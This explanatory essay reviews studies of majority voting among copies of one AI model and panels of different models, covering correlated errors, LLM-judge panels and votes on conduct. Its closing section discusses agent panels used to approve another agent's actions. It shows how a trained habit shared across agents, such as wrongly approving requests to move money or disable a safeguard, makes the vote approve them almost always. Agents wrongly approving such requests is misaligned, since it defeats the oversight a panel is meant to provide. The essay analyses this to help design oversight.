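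Making copies more random doesn't help when they answer directly. The temperature setting controls how random a model's choice of words is. When the researchers raised it from 0.2 to 1.0 for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on graduate-level science questions, the share of questions that at least one of 30 copies got right rose from 33.3% to 47.5%. The correlation fell from 0.97 to 0.80, but the extra variety was mostly wrong answers, and the vote's accuracy went from 30.8% to 29.3%.

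If a model's answer is a single word, temperature changes how unequal the probabilities of the possible answers are but not their order. The most probable answer is therefore the same at every temperature, and a vote among unlimited copies returns the answer that one copy gives at temperature zero, where the model always picks the most probable word. Voting can do more when the model reasons first, because many lines of reasoning can lead to the same answer and the vote adds up their probabilities, which no single run does.

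### Self-consistency and where its gains stop

Wang and colleagues' self-consistency method exploits this, and with 40 samples it raised PaLM's accuracy from 56.5% to 74.4%. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* puts the start of diminishing returns at about the same number of samples. A model that is right 70% of the time on three quarters of questions and 15% of the time on the rest would show almost the same pattern, with 56% accuracy from one sample and 75% from an unlimited vote. PaLM made many slips on problems it could usually solve, and a vote can correct those.

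Newer models solve such problems more reliably at the first attempt. *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge* (2025) found that the gains on more recent models level off early, and that accuracy sometimes falls at high sample counts. The paper suggests that extra samples add noise on problems the model has already solved. The theory suggests a different cause, because accuracy should fall with more samples if some problems have a wrong answer that is only slightly more frequent than the correct one, as with the economists' difficult questions.

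In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, Bahuguna (2026) had two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B, answer 198 graduate-level science questions 64 times each. Voting over the 64 samples made a correct answer less likely on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen and 65.7% for Llama, but average accuracy rose from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama. Most of the losses were small, because a model that is right 10% of the time on a question can lose only 10 points there, while the largest gains reached 66 and 70 points. Llama's results are less informative because random guessing would score 25%.

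Agreement among the samples was a poor guide to whether a verdict was correct. When at least three quarters of Qwen's samples agreed, their answer was right 52.5% of the time. When at least three quarters of Llama's samples agreed, their answer was right 28.6% of the time, slightly less often than when fewer than half agreed. If copies agree because they share a habit, a near-unanimous vote shows only how strong that habit is.

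Longer reasoning can make a model's errors rarer but more alike. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested Qwen3 models of two sizes, which can answer with or without written reasoning from the same weights. Across five benchmarks, reasoning cut the share of problems on which fewer than half of eight samples were right from an average of 36.9% to 13.6%. But the probability that two wrong answers matched rose in all ten combinations of model size and benchmark. For the smaller model on competition mathematics, it rose from 0.38 to 0.51.

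Reasoning therefore reduced the number of habitual errors but made the ones that were left harder to outvote. In a wider comparison of eight models on the competition problems, voting over eight samples removed about a quarter of the remaining errors, whether or not the models reasoned. Althoubi also tried weighting each vote by signs of the model's confidence, such as the probability it gave its answer. None of 280 combinations of weighting method, model and benchmark did significantly better than a plain vote.

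Very large reported losses from voting may have other causes. *Beyond the Answer Key* (2026) asked models to check the steps of mathematical solutions. On an altered version of one task, majority voting lowered the score of OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B from 76.3% to 32.0%, and the paper concludes that voting reinforces a wrong rule that a model applies consistently. If both scores are plain accuracy, something besides voting, perhaps the sampling settings, must also have changed. A model with an average accuracy of 76.3% must be right more than half the time on at least 52.6% of problems, so a majority of its samples can't score below 52.6%.

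### Frontier models

There is less evidence on the most capable models, and some of it comes from rewording questions instead of sampling repeatedly. Bahuguna summarizes a study by Zhang and colleagues (2026) in which GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 answered about nine in ten finance questions correctly. When the researchers rephrased the questions without changing their meaning, 60% of all errors had a consistency score of at least 0.8, and 77.7% of those were identical across every version. So in nearly half of all errors, the model gave the same wrong answer every time, and voting over the different versions can't correct them.

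*AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (2026) used models to predict how individual people would vote. Claude gave the same prediction in all five runs for more than 99% of people, and Meta's Llama did so for 84% to 90%. For the group the models represented worst, five runs were no better than one, within statistical error. When a model almost always gives the same answer to a question, its problem-specific competence on that question is close to 0 or 1, and a majority vote almost always gives the same answer as a single run.

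### Averaging estimates instead of voting

For numerical questions, the natural way to combine the agents' estimates is to average them. If the agents all lean towards the correct answer, a majority vote among many copies is almost certain to be right, but an average keeps whatever error the estimates have in common.

Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, measured this with Fermi problems, which ask for a rough estimate of a quantity that is hard to look up, such as the length of the line that all the people in Australia would form if they joined hands. The researchers collected 2.51 million answers to 529 such questions from 15 open-weight models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. The models worked in teams of 2 to 30 copies, and the copies gave these answers before communicating with each other.

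The study measures error in orders of magnitude, so an estimate that is ten times too high has an error of +1. A team's estimate is the geometric mean of its members' estimates, which makes its error the average of theirs. For draw k on question j, the error splits into three parts:

$$e_{jk}=\mu+c_j+u_{jk}$$

Here μ is the model's overall bias, c<sub>j</sub> is the additional error that all its draws share on question j, and u<sub>jk</sub> is the remaining error of draw k. Let A be the variance of c<sub>j</sub> over questions, and B the variance among draws on the same question, averaged over questions. A team of N agents then has an expected squared error of μ² + A + B/N, so adding agents reduces only B/N.

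The shared part of the variance, A/(A + B), had a median of 0.906 across the models. For a typical model, a team of any size can therefore remove at most about 9% of the variance, and thirty copies reduce it about as much as 1.1 independent ones would. Teams of thirty had a median of 1.7% lower average absolute error than a single agent, and at most 5.4% lower, with errors capped at five orders of magnitude.

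To estimate how much averaging would help without a shared error, the researchers kept the size of each draw's error but chose its sign at random. With random signs, teams of thirty would have cut the error by 74% to 79%. The real teams cut it by less because their members erred in the same direction, not because they influenced one another. After the researchers subtracted the average error on each question in each run, the correlation between two teammates' errors was between −0.010 and 0.032.

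All 15 models overestimated small quantities and underestimated large ones, which shifted their estimates towards about a million. This pattern accounted for a median of only 17% of the shared variance. Correcting the estimates with a formula fitted to questions with known answers removed the overall bias μ but left A about the same, because the formula uses only the estimate and can't identify the questions where that estimate is wrong. An audit found likely mistakes in the answer key for 5.5% of the questions, too few to be the main source of the shared error.

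Debate made the copies agree more closely without making them much more accurate. Over three rounds in teams of five, the spread of the estimates shrank by 93%, while A changed by a median of 0.9%. The team's error after debate was 2.1% lower than a single agent's, but debate took fifteen times as many model calls. In a separate set of runs, agents that revised their own answers without seeing other agents' answers did at least as well as those that debated. A software fault misreported some teammates' answers in 22.5% of the teams, but excluding those teams didn't change the result.

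One study of voting includes a debate among five copies about the Australian line, for which the reference answer is about 46 million metres. Four copies estimated 2.5 to 4 million metres and one estimated 25 million. By the third round, that copy had divided its estimate by ten to match the majority, although it had been told that consensus wasn't the goal.

Higher temperature again added variety without much benefit. For four of the models, raising it from 0.4 to 1.0 more than quadrupled the spread of estimates within a team but changed the team's error by about 1% at most. Mixing five models of similar accuracy reduced the error by 6.6% compared with teams that each used copies of just one of those models. But none of 4,928 mixtures did significantly better than copies of the most accurate model.

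The gain from averaging depends on the questions. On 500 Science Olympiad estimation questions, averaging thirty copies reduced the error by a median of 1.0%. On 15 questions about counting objects in containers, the median reduction was 2.1%, but gpt-oss-20b's error fell by 21.7%. The shared part of its error there was only 0.19, so averaging could remove much more.

The experiments also leave out the systems for which people now make the strongest claims. All the models were open-weight, 11 of the 15 had fewer than 15 billion parameters, and the researchers switched off extended reasoning. The figure of 0.906 describes errors in estimates, not the correlation between votes, so it doesn't show how much the same models would gain from voting on yes/no questions.

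### Different prompts and separate memories

Giving each copy its own prompt makes part of the shared input a private cause of its vote. If each copy draws its prompt at random from a large pool, the votes are independent given the question, and each copy's competence is its average accuracy over the prompts. As the number of copies grows, the vote converges on the most frequent answer across the whole pool. This helps when a particular wording triggers the error, but if the model has learned something false, the same wrong answer will probably win under most prompts.

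The few direct comparisons show small gains at best. *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026) put questions about legal documents to four models and took a majority of three calls. With identical prompts, voting changed accuracy by between −0.40 and +0.41 percentage points. With three different prompts, the gain was between 0.19 and 1.11 points, but that test used only 30 questions, and a test on 93 more didn't establish any benefit. In the Fermi study, giving each agent a different template for breaking down the problem reduced the error by 4.6%. That result was no longer significant after the researchers corrected for testing six such changes, and the agents were five different models, not copies.

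Changing how candidate answers are generated changes the vote's errors more for some models than for others. *From Apparent Search Gains to Selection Failures* (2026) had models plan multi-step workflows and compared two procedures for generating the candidate plans. On 15 tasks where Qwen3.5-9B's vote was wrong under both procedures, it chose the same wrong plan 14 times. GPT-4o-mini's vote chose the same wrong plan under both procedures on only 5 of 22 tasks. Qwen's errors seem to come mostly from the model, while GPT-4o-mini's seem to depend more on the procedure.

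Separate memories could matter more, because they can hold different evidence. None of these studies tested them, but the theory can predict their effect. Suppose each copy reads one document, which is sound 70% of the time and misleading otherwise. A copy is right 90% of the time if its document is sound and 20% of the time if it is misleading. If eleven copies read the same document, their majority is right about 70% of the time, and adding copies won't help. If each reads a different document and the documents mislead independently, each copy is right 69% of the time on every question, and the majority of eleven is right 91% of the time. The majority's accuracy would approach 100% as the group grew.

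The gain disappears if the memories have a common origin. Copies that run the same search will tend to retrieve the same pages, and copies that write their own notes will tend to make the same mistakes in them. Even if the copies read independent documents, a false belief in their shared weights can lead them all to misread them.

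## Different AI models voting

Models from different developers have different weights and training, so a panel that mixes them seems closer to Condorcet's independent voters than a panel of copies of one model.

Software engineers had a similar hope in the 1970s for N-version programming, in which several teams write a program to the same specification without consulting one another, and the finished programs vote on each output. The method assumes that programs written separately rarely fail on the same inputs. Knight and Leveson tested this in 1986 and found that such programs often failed together. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, attribute the shared failures to teams that interpreted an ambiguous specification the same way or chose similar designs.

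### Programs written by different models

Nogueira and colleagues repeated the experiment with AI. Twelve models wrote programs for 224 programming-contest problems, in five languages and with three styles of prompt. The researchers picked problems that were neither very easy nor very hard for such models. They discarded every program that failed three basic tests and ran the rest on about 30 tests per problem.

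If failures were independent, two programs that each failed three of ten tests would share 0.9 failures on average. The real pairs shared more failures than this calculation predicts, by about two standard deviations on average, and the excess was statistically significant for 66% of pairs. The excess was larger for edge cases, such as the largest input a problem allows. Part of that difference may arise because the statistic grows with the number of tests, and there were twice as many edge cases as ordinary tests. The calculation also treats all tests as equally hard, so some of the overlap is due to certain tests being harder than others.

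Voting among five programs raised the average probability of passing every test from 0.88 for a single program to 0.91. That gain was 44% of what independent failures would have produced, and the share fell to 24% when all five programs came from the same model. Mixing programming languages or prompts made much less difference than mixing models. The best-matched pair, OpenAI's GPT-OSS and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, achieved 69% of the possible gain, but no combination beat the best single model. GPT-OSS was right 98% of the time on its own, and the most accurate pair, which included it, was right 97% of the time.

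The researchers also read roughly 650 of the faulty programs. On one problem, most of the 34 programs that failed made the same mistake, even though they failed in 16 different patterns. They tried to decide whether cells in a grid were connected from totals such as the grid's size, without looking at how the cells were arranged.

### How often models give the same wrong answer

*Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) summarizes a 2025 study in which Kim and colleagues compared models' mistakes on multiple-choice questions. Among 71 models, two models that were both wrong on a question chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with one third by chance. Models agreed more in their errors if they shared a developer or base architecture, and also if both were accurate.

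In the other study, Goel and colleagues found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable. They also found that a model acting as a judge gives higher scores to models whose mistakes resemble its own, and that this effect is larger for small judges. Both groups of researchers warn against measuring similarity by raw agreement. Two independent models that are each right 90% of the time agree on at least 81% of questions because both are right.

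More recent models show the same clustering of wrong answers. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models on 305 four-option multiple-choice questions, without internet access and at temperature zero. Law students and the project's legal team wrote the questions, and specialists reviewed them. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right on 90.5% of the questions and the worst on 57.7%. A vote among all 15 was right on 84.3%.

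When the models were wrong on the same question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. But at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, all but five. The vote was wrong on about 48 questions, so on about 43 of them at least one model was right but the others outvoted it.

### Nine judges, two effective votes

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much independent information a panel of AI judges provides. The panel had nine models from seven developers, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B. Each judge read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and the most common label counted as the correct answer.

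The average correlation between two judges' votes was 0.39, so the nine votes were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. On a yes/no question, two independent voters who settle ties with a coin toss are right exactly as often as one. The judges chose among three answers, which lets voting help slightly more. Their combined vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 67.5% for the average judge and 71.8% for the best one.

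Kohli compared the panel with a simulated panel of independent judges. For each model, he estimated how often it gives each label when a particular label is correct, separately for questions with low, medium and high disagreement among people. He then drew the nine votes independently from those frequencies. The simulated panel was right about 94% of the time, 22 percentage points more than the real one.

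The nine judges were all right or all wrong much more often than independent judges would have been. Independent judges would all have been right on about 29 of the 1,000 questions and all wrong on fewer than one. The actual judges were all right on 290 and all wrong on 51. On 29 of those 51, they all picked the same wrong label, so the panel was unanimous on 319 questions and right on 90.9% of them. Equally accurate independent judges would be right 99.99% of the time when they all agreed.

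The result hardly changed when Kohli reworded the prompt, reversed the label order or raised the temperature. When the models reasoned step by step before answering, the correlation rose to 0.46 and the panel's accuracy fell to 69.2%. On three other sets of questions, including one that asked which of two chatbot replies was better, the panel was worth 2.0 to 2.5 votes.

A larger panel doesn't help much. In Kohli's data, five judges were equivalent to 1.96 effective votes on average, and an unlimited number with the same correlation would be equivalent to 2.56. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) tested 32 models on questions from the same source and found only 1.97 to 2.23 effective votes, depending on the task.

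Li and Hai had 28 models judge 1,557 items. The models decided whether evidence supports a claim, whether a mathematical solution is correct, whether a program works, or whether an answer is true or a popular misconception. Each model judged every item once at temperature 0 and three times at temperature 0.7, for a total of 174,384 votes. The latent correlation between open-weight models of different families averaged about 0.58 on good items and 0.60 on bad ones. The median latent correlation between repeated answers from the same model was 1.00.

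For voters who are right 80% of the time, the figures for different families convert to a vote correlation close to Kohli's 0.39. Mixing families is clearly better than resampling one model, but the error-floor formula implies that even a majority vote among unlimited such voters would have an error rate between 21% and 90% of a single voter's, depending on which measured correlation applies.

### Li and Hai's voting thresholds

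Li and Hai also asked how many approvals a committee should require when approving a bad proposal and rejecting a good one are not equally harmful. They defined a rule's loss as the probability that it rejects a good proposal plus κ times the probability that it approves a bad one, where κ is large if bad proposals are common or very harmful to approve. They tested committees of three to nine voters and values of κ from 0.25 to 4, using half of the items to choose thresholds and the other half to check them.

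Majority rule had an average loss of 60.25 (losses are multiplied by 100). Choosing the threshold to suit κ, while assuming independent votes, cut this to 52.50, and also accounting for the measured correlations cut it to 50.77. So 82% of the improvement came from choosing the threshold to suit κ and only 18% from modelling the shared errors, although the thresholds chosen with and without the correlations differed in 41% of cases.

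Correlation can also make unanimous approval weaker evidence for a proposal than a split vote. Suppose that each of five judges approves a good proposal independently with probability 0.8, while all five approve a bad proposal a quarter of the time and all reject it otherwise. All five approve 33% of good proposals and 25% of bad ones. Exactly four approve 41% of good proposals and no bad ones. Li and Hai prove that an effect of this kind can occur when votes are more strongly correlated on bad proposals than on good ones.

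### Is shared training data the cause?

The usual explanation for these correlations is that developers train their models on much the same text. That text would be a common cause of the votes, because it would affect every model's weights and, through them, every vote. This is plausible, but at least three other causes would produce similar data.

The simplest explanation for the shortfall is that some questions are hard for everybody. Kohli allowed for this by making the simulated judges do worse on questions where people disagreed more, and found that difficulty explained only 6.8% of the shortfall. Sorting the questions into ten levels of difficulty instead of three raised the figure to 13.5%. But this adjustment is based on difficulty for people, so it misses questions that are easy for people and confusing for every language model.

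Kohli's comparison with humans suggests the same thing. He drew ten human labels at random for each question and calculated that they were worth 5.8 independent votes, compared with 2.2 for the models. That corresponds to a correlation of about 0.08 between people and 0.39 between models. Since the ten labels were random draws from the same hundred, they were independent given the question, so the human correlation reflects only how much the questions vary in difficulty for people. The much larger correlation among the models must come from something that affects models more than people, which could be shared training data or any weakness common to current language models.

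Mistakes in the answer key can also make independent votes look correlated. Suppose that several models answer yes/no questions independently and are each right 90% of the time, but the key is wrong on 5% of questions. Each model then agrees with the key 90% of the time on questions where the key is right and 10% of the time where it is wrong. That alone gives a correlation of 0.25 between any two models' scores on each question.

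On 22 of the 51 questions that all of Kohli's judges got wrong, fewer than half of the human labellers had chosen the supposedly correct label, so these questions may have no single right answer. They can't explain the whole result, because the nine judges were still worth only 2.7 votes on the 179 questions where at least 80% of people agreed. Manrique and colleagues had a single specialist review most areas of law and didn't measure whether two reviewers would have agreed, so errors in the answer key could also account for some of the 87%.

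Models may also come to make the same mistakes as they improve, whatever they trained on. An improving model first stops making the mistakes that are easy to avoid. Its remaining mistakes are mostly on questions that mislead almost every solver, so other good models make them too. This would explain Kim and colleagues' finding that accurate models agree more in their errors, and Goel and colleagues' finding about capability.

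The evidence on convergence is mixed. When Kohli kept only the best judge from each family, the seven judges were worth 1.93 votes, less than the average of 2.09 for seven judges. But Nogueira and colleagues found that stronger models fail on more distinctive sets of tests than weaker ones, because they avoid the simple errors that weak models have in common. The two kinds of study measure different things, since two programs can fail different tests even if few of their failures are of an unusual kind, while a multiple-choice question offers only two or three wrong answers to agree on.

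### Does it help to choose different families?

If models err alike because they share training data, models from the same developer should be the most alike, since they presumably share the most data. The studies that compare them give the following correlations of votes:

| Study | Same family | Different families |
|---|---|---|
| Kohli, sentence pairs | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| Liu, average of five benchmarks | 0.52 | 0.47 |
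| *SynthAVE* | 0.53 | 0.34 |

Only the last shows a large difference. Kohli's panel has just two pairs from the same family, one from OpenAI and one from Meta, so his estimate is imprecise. His three most correlated pairs each combine models from different families: Claude with Gemini at 0.60, GPT-4o with Claude at 0.59 and Mistral with DeepSeek at 0.56. In a test on chatbot replies, the gap between same-family and different-family pairs was larger, at 0.11.

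In *LLMs as a Jury*, Liu (2026) compared three sizes of the Qwen model with four models from different developers. The models from different developers were less correlated on average, but only because of two sets of mathematics problems. On the other three benchmarks, the Qwen models were slightly less correlated than the mixed models. Li and Hai adjusted for model capability and task type, and the margin of error for their estimate of the family effect on bad items included zero, so they didn't detect an effect but couldn't rule one out.

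*SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 judges to check labels for online-shopping data. Each judge is a combination of a model and a prompt, so some of the same-family pairs may be the same model with different prompts. That would raise the figure of 0.53.

A small family effect doesn't show whether training data causes the correlation between models' votes. The effect would be small if data didn't matter, but also if every developer trained on almost the same public text, because models from different developers would then share nearly as much data as models from the same developer.

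Choosing models from different families may also fail to make one a better check on another. Pavlíček and colleagues tested a procedure on 300 real claims in which models proposed quotations for or against each claim, another model audited the quotations, and a program computed the verdict. Using an auditor from a different family did not make the verdicts more accurate, or more independent of the verdicts of a single model that judged the same evidence.

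Nogueira and colleagues argue that memorized solutions are not the main reason programs fail together. If the models were reproducing programs they had seen, the strongest models should have the most similar failures, but theirs were the least similar. A memorized correct solution also wouldn't fail any test. These points count against copying, but the models could still have learned the same habits of reasoning from the same text, such as judging a grid by its totals.

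None of these studies isolated the effect of training data. That would take training models of the same design on texts that overlap to different degrees, then testing them on questions with carefully checked answers. The studies instead compared finished models, which also resemble one another in architecture, in how developers tune them to follow instructions, and perhaps in having learned from one another's outputs. The evidence so far shows that models from different developers share many errors, but not how much of this comes from shared data.

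### Better than the average member, but often not the best

A vote usually does better than the panel's average member. Kohli's panel beat its average judge by 4.5 percentage points, and five programs beat an average program by three points in the study by Nogueira and colleagues. It is much harder for a vote to beat the best member:

| Panel | Best member | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| Kohli, nine judges, sentence pairs | 71.8% | 72.0% |
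| Kohli, nine judges, sentence pairs from another source | 84.2% | 77.7% |
| Kohli, nine judges, plausible explanations | 91.2% | 88.7% |
| Kohli, nine judges, chatbot replies | 95.5% | 92.7% |
| Manrique and colleagues, 15 models, Colombian law | 90.5% | 84.3% |
| *SLMJury*, best three of five judges | 89.55% | 89.61% |

*SLMJury* (2026) tested all ten possible panels of three drawn from its five best judges. The panels scored between 88.82% and 89.61%, because the top judges made mostly the same mistakes. In these results, one good judge is as accurate as three and costs a third as much.

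A majority vote is less accurate than its best member when the members differ greatly in accuracy and the weaker ones tend to make the same errors. In Manrique and colleagues' study, the best model was 33 percentage points more accurate than the worst, yet each had one vote. Removing a member can therefore make the vote more accurate. When Kohli removed one judge at a time, accuracy rose in six of nine cases. The largest gain, 1.3 points, came from removing Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose errors were closely correlated with those of Claude and GPT-4o.

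Comparing the panel with its best member is somewhat unfair to the panel, because finding the best member takes a set of questions with known answers, and a model that leads on one kind of question may not lead on another. Picking the best member after seeing the results also slightly overstates its accuracy. With 1,000 questions, each judge's measured accuracy has a standard error of about 1.4 points, so the top score among nine similar judges is probably partly luck, though luck can't explain a gap of 6.5 points.

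### The case for mixed panels

Without an answer key, the realistic options are to trust one model, ask it many times, or ask different models. Several studies from 2026 favour asking different models.

Liu compared two ways of choosing among twelve solutions that one model, Qwen3-235B, wrote for each problem. The first chose the most common answer among the twelve. For the second, four models from different developers, including Qwen, solved the problem independently, and Liu chose the solution whose answer had the most support among the four. The second method raised accuracy from 65.4% to 72.6% on 674 olympiad problems. On a mathematics contest with 30 problems, it raised the number correct from 11 to 17, the largest gain in percentage points. The gains were only 0.5 to 2.6 points on three sets of questions about graduate science, general knowledge and school mathematics.

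The comparison also holds when the four models vote directly. On the 30-problem contest, they got 70.0% right with one answer each, while a vote of 32 answers from Qwen alone got 43.3%. This contest is the most favourable case, however. Liu compared panels of different models with repeated answers from equally accurate single models, and the panels scored 12.5 to 16.7 points higher on that contest. On the following year's contest and on the science questions, the difference was between −0.8 and 3.6 points.

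Liu also explains when a mixed panel will fail. He assumes that each problem has its own competence, drawn from a beta distribution as in the Pólya model, and that a model that errs gives one particular common wrong answer with probability s and an unusual one otherwise. All M models then agree on the wrong answer with probability

$$s^M\prod_{j=0}^{M-1}\frac{(1-a)k+j}{k+j},\qquad k=\frac{1}{\rho}-1$$

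where a is the models' average accuracy and ρ the correlation of their votes. The product is the probability that all of them are wrong. For four models with an accuracy of 0.8 and a correlation of 0.5, it is 0.07, compared with 0.0016 for independent models. If half of all wrong answers are the common one, the four agree on it only 0.4% of the time. On a yes/no question there is only one wrong answer, so s is 1 and they agree on it 7% of the time.

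This explains why mixed panels do well on mathematics problems, which have very many possible wrong answers, and badly on tests with few possible answers. Liu's formulas predicted his panel's accuracy to within about three points on average over seven benchmarks. The formulas use the correlation, the accuracy and the pattern of wrong answers as inputs, which must be measured on a sample of questions with known answers.

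Unanimity is also more informative in some subjects than in others. Liu's four models agreed on 85% of 500 mathematics problems, and 99.5% of those unanimous answers were correct. On the graduate science questions, only 76.9% of their unanimous answers were correct.

The science figure may be too pessimistic. On six of the 198 science questions, all four models gave the same answer that was marked wrong, but Liu found that two of those answers were correct and only differed in format from the key. A third was arguably correct too, since the models gave an energy as 1,900 kilojoules per mole and the key had 11.44 kilojoules per gram, which Liu describes as the same quantity in another unit. The panel scored only 37% on all 198 questions, so the grading may have rejected other correct answers.

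Mixing models has also helped panels with a low effective number of votes. *SynthAVE*'s 21 judges were worth about 2.6 independent votes, but the panel was more accurate than any single judge. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* found that swapping at most two members of a panel could raise both its accuracy and its effective number of votes. The models removed were among the six most accurate, and their replacements ranked 15th to 32nd. The strong models had been duplicating one another's votes, so a weaker model with different errors added more than another strong one.

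## Votes on questions of value and conduct

Every panel described so far voted on questions with an answer key, even if the key contained mistakes. AI agents can also vote on conduct, where nobody has a key. Suppose an agent that handles a company's email asks to forward a customer's file to an outside contractor, and 101 other agents vote to approve or reject the request. The jury theorems apply to this vote only if one of the two choices is correct regardless of how the agents vote.

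### What could make a vote correct

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, logical, empirical or normative facts can make a decision correct. The jury theorems apply both to empirical questions, such as whether a contractor has signed a confidentiality agreement, and to normative ones, such as whether a company ought to share a file with the contractor.

The correct vote might be the one that matches a moral fact. If sharing the file is wrong, rejecting the request is correct whatever anyone thinks. Some philosophers deny that such facts exist and hold that moral judgments express attitudes, much as judgments of taste do. Duncan Black, who rediscovered Condorcet's theorem, dismissed the idea of an independent standard of correctness in elections. Even if moral facts exist, nobody can check whether agents are right on more than half of moral questions without a list of those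 facts. Vote tallies don't help, because voters who lean wrong produce the same tallies as voters who lean right.

A society can also construct a standard, for instance through a law, a professional code or a reasoned agreement. The Encyclopedia accepts such a standard as long as it was constructed before the vote. If the agents' own vote created the standard, the majority would be right by definition and the theorem would be trivial. The usual objection is that standards differ between societies and that people disagree within them. Researchers often get around this by counting the majority answer of a few human judges as correct. Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues do this in *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026), but they treat the judges' majority answer only as a pragmatic point of comparison, not as moral truth.

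A majority answer also hides how divided people are. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) asks a model about a dilemma as many times as people have judged it, then compares the share of the model's answers that call the action acceptable with the share of people's judgments that do. Voting can worsen this match. If 60% of people accept an action, a model that accepts it 60% of the time matches them exactly, but a majority of 101 such answers accepts it 98% of the time.

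The least contested candidate is the standard of conduct that an agent's developers intended. They set it before any vote takes place, so it meets the Encyclopedia's condition without any theory of ethics. The standard has to be what they intended rather than what training produced, because no agent could fall short of that.

This standard has weaknesses. If developers never thought about contractors, there may be no intended answer. They may also have intended something foolish or self-serving. In a panel of models from several companies, two agents can vote differently and both be correct, each by its own developer's standard. The Encyclopedia describes jury theorems for a similar case, in which each voter tries to judge what is correct for that voter alone. Under suitable assumptions, the majority then tends to find the answer that is correct for most voters, which here would be the answer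 that most agents' developers intended.

If the developers' standard is the only one we accept, the mathematics stays the same, and competence means the probability that an agent votes as its developers intended. A large majority of competent, independent agents will almost certainly vote as intended, whether or not the intention is good. Suppose that the intended answer is morally right on 95% of requests and that each agent gives it 90% of the time. One agent is then morally right 86% of the time, and a large majority 95% of the time. On the other 5% of requests, the agents that depart from the standard by accident give the morally right answer, but the majority outvotes them.

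### Random and systematic deviations

An agent deviates from the standard when it approves a request that the standard rules out or rejects one that the standard allows. The deviation rate on a request is the probability that an agent deviates on it, which equals 1 minus the agent's problem-specific competence.

Random deviations differ from agent to agent. One agent misreads a name, and another starts its answer with an unlucky word and then reasons its way to the wrong verdict. A systematic deviation pushes most agents the same way on the same requests. For example, training may have rewarded agents for approving anything marked urgent.

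If each of the 101 agents independently deviates on 10% of ordinary requests, the probability that a majority of at least 51 deviates on the same request is about 1 in 10<sup>24</sup>. But if training has left each agent with a 70% chance of wrongly approving one class of requests, the theorem works in reverse, and the majority approves wrongly in all but about 1 case in 77,000.

If this class makes up 2% of 10,000 requests, the two ways of deciding compare as follows:

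| Wrong decisions | One agent | Majority of 101 |
|---|---|---|
| 9,800 ordinary requests | 980 | 0 |
| 200 requests in the affected class | 140 | 200 |
| All requests | 1,120 | 200 |

The vote raises overall accuracy from 88.8% to 98%, so it looks like an improvement to anyone who sees only that figure. But it also adds 60 wrong approvals in the affected class. The company may be worse off if that class contains the requests that matter most, such as requests to move money or disable a safeguard.

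If each of 101 agents has a 70% chance of wrongly approving such a request, the majority approves it almost every time. If 71 of them have firmly learned the wrong rule, the majority is wrong every time. But if training had taught the agents to approve wrongly only 40% of the time, the majority would do so on about 2% of such requests. A vote can therefore remove a bad habit that training caused, as long as most agents don't act on it.

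### Do AI models share moral leans?

In *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) put 22 moral dilemmas to a representative sample of 285 Americans and to several language models (GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 and Claude 3.5, according to 404 Media). The models favoured inaction more strongly than people did, and they changed their advice depending on which option counted as "yes". People showed no yes–no bias, according to PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*. A model biased towards "no" may advise against either leaving an important call to help a roommate or staying on the call, depending on which one it is asked about.

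Lee, Song and colleagues (2026), in *OMIT the Action*, tested the preference for inaction on a larger scale. In one scenario, a friend can put down a badly injured deer. In the first version, the friend is waiting for an instruction, and the question is whether to give it. In the second, the friend is about to act, and the question is whether to stop him. If someone answers no both times, the deer is killed only in the second version.

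The researchers kept 218 such pairs on which a panel of simulated philosophers disagreed, and gave them to eight models. The models chose inaction both times on between 6% (Gemini 2.0 Flash) and 55% (Gemma 3 12B) of the pairs. All of them except Gemini, which chose action both times on 23% of the pairs, chose inaction both times more often than action both times. Every model also chose inaction both times more often on the selected pairs than on a sample of the discarded ones (30% against 12% on average), which suggests that the same kinds of dilemma affect different models. A majority vote goes wrong when more than half of the models go wrong on the same pair, and these rates don't show how often that happens.

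Their measure has the advantage of not requiring a judgment about which answer is morally right, since the two answers conflict if only the outcome matters. But some moral standards hold people more responsible for what they do than for what they allow. Under such a standard, one could decline both to order the deer's death and to interfere, so choosing inaction both times isn't always a deviation.

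Machidon and colleagues come closer to measuring shared deviations. Three people and three models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2) judged each of 500 short moral cases. Each model matched the human majority on 88% to 89% of the cases, and pairs of models agreed with each other on 91% on average. If the models had departed from the human majority independently, two of them would have agreed on only about 80%. These figures imply that when one model departed from the majority, another did too about 60% of the time. The correlation between their votes was therefore roughly 0.56, which made the three worth about 1.4 independent votes. Some of this correlation may come from faulty labels, since only three people judged each case.

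The models also gave similar reasons. For everyday moral cases, human and model judges picked the principles behind a verdict of "wrong" from a list that included harm, honesty and respect. Machidon and colleagues divided the number of principles that two judges shared by the number picked by at least one of them. This overlap averaged 0.69 between models, 0.42 between people and 0.35 between a model and a person. A panel of models can reach the human verdict for reasons that people wouldn't give, and may disagree with people on a new case.

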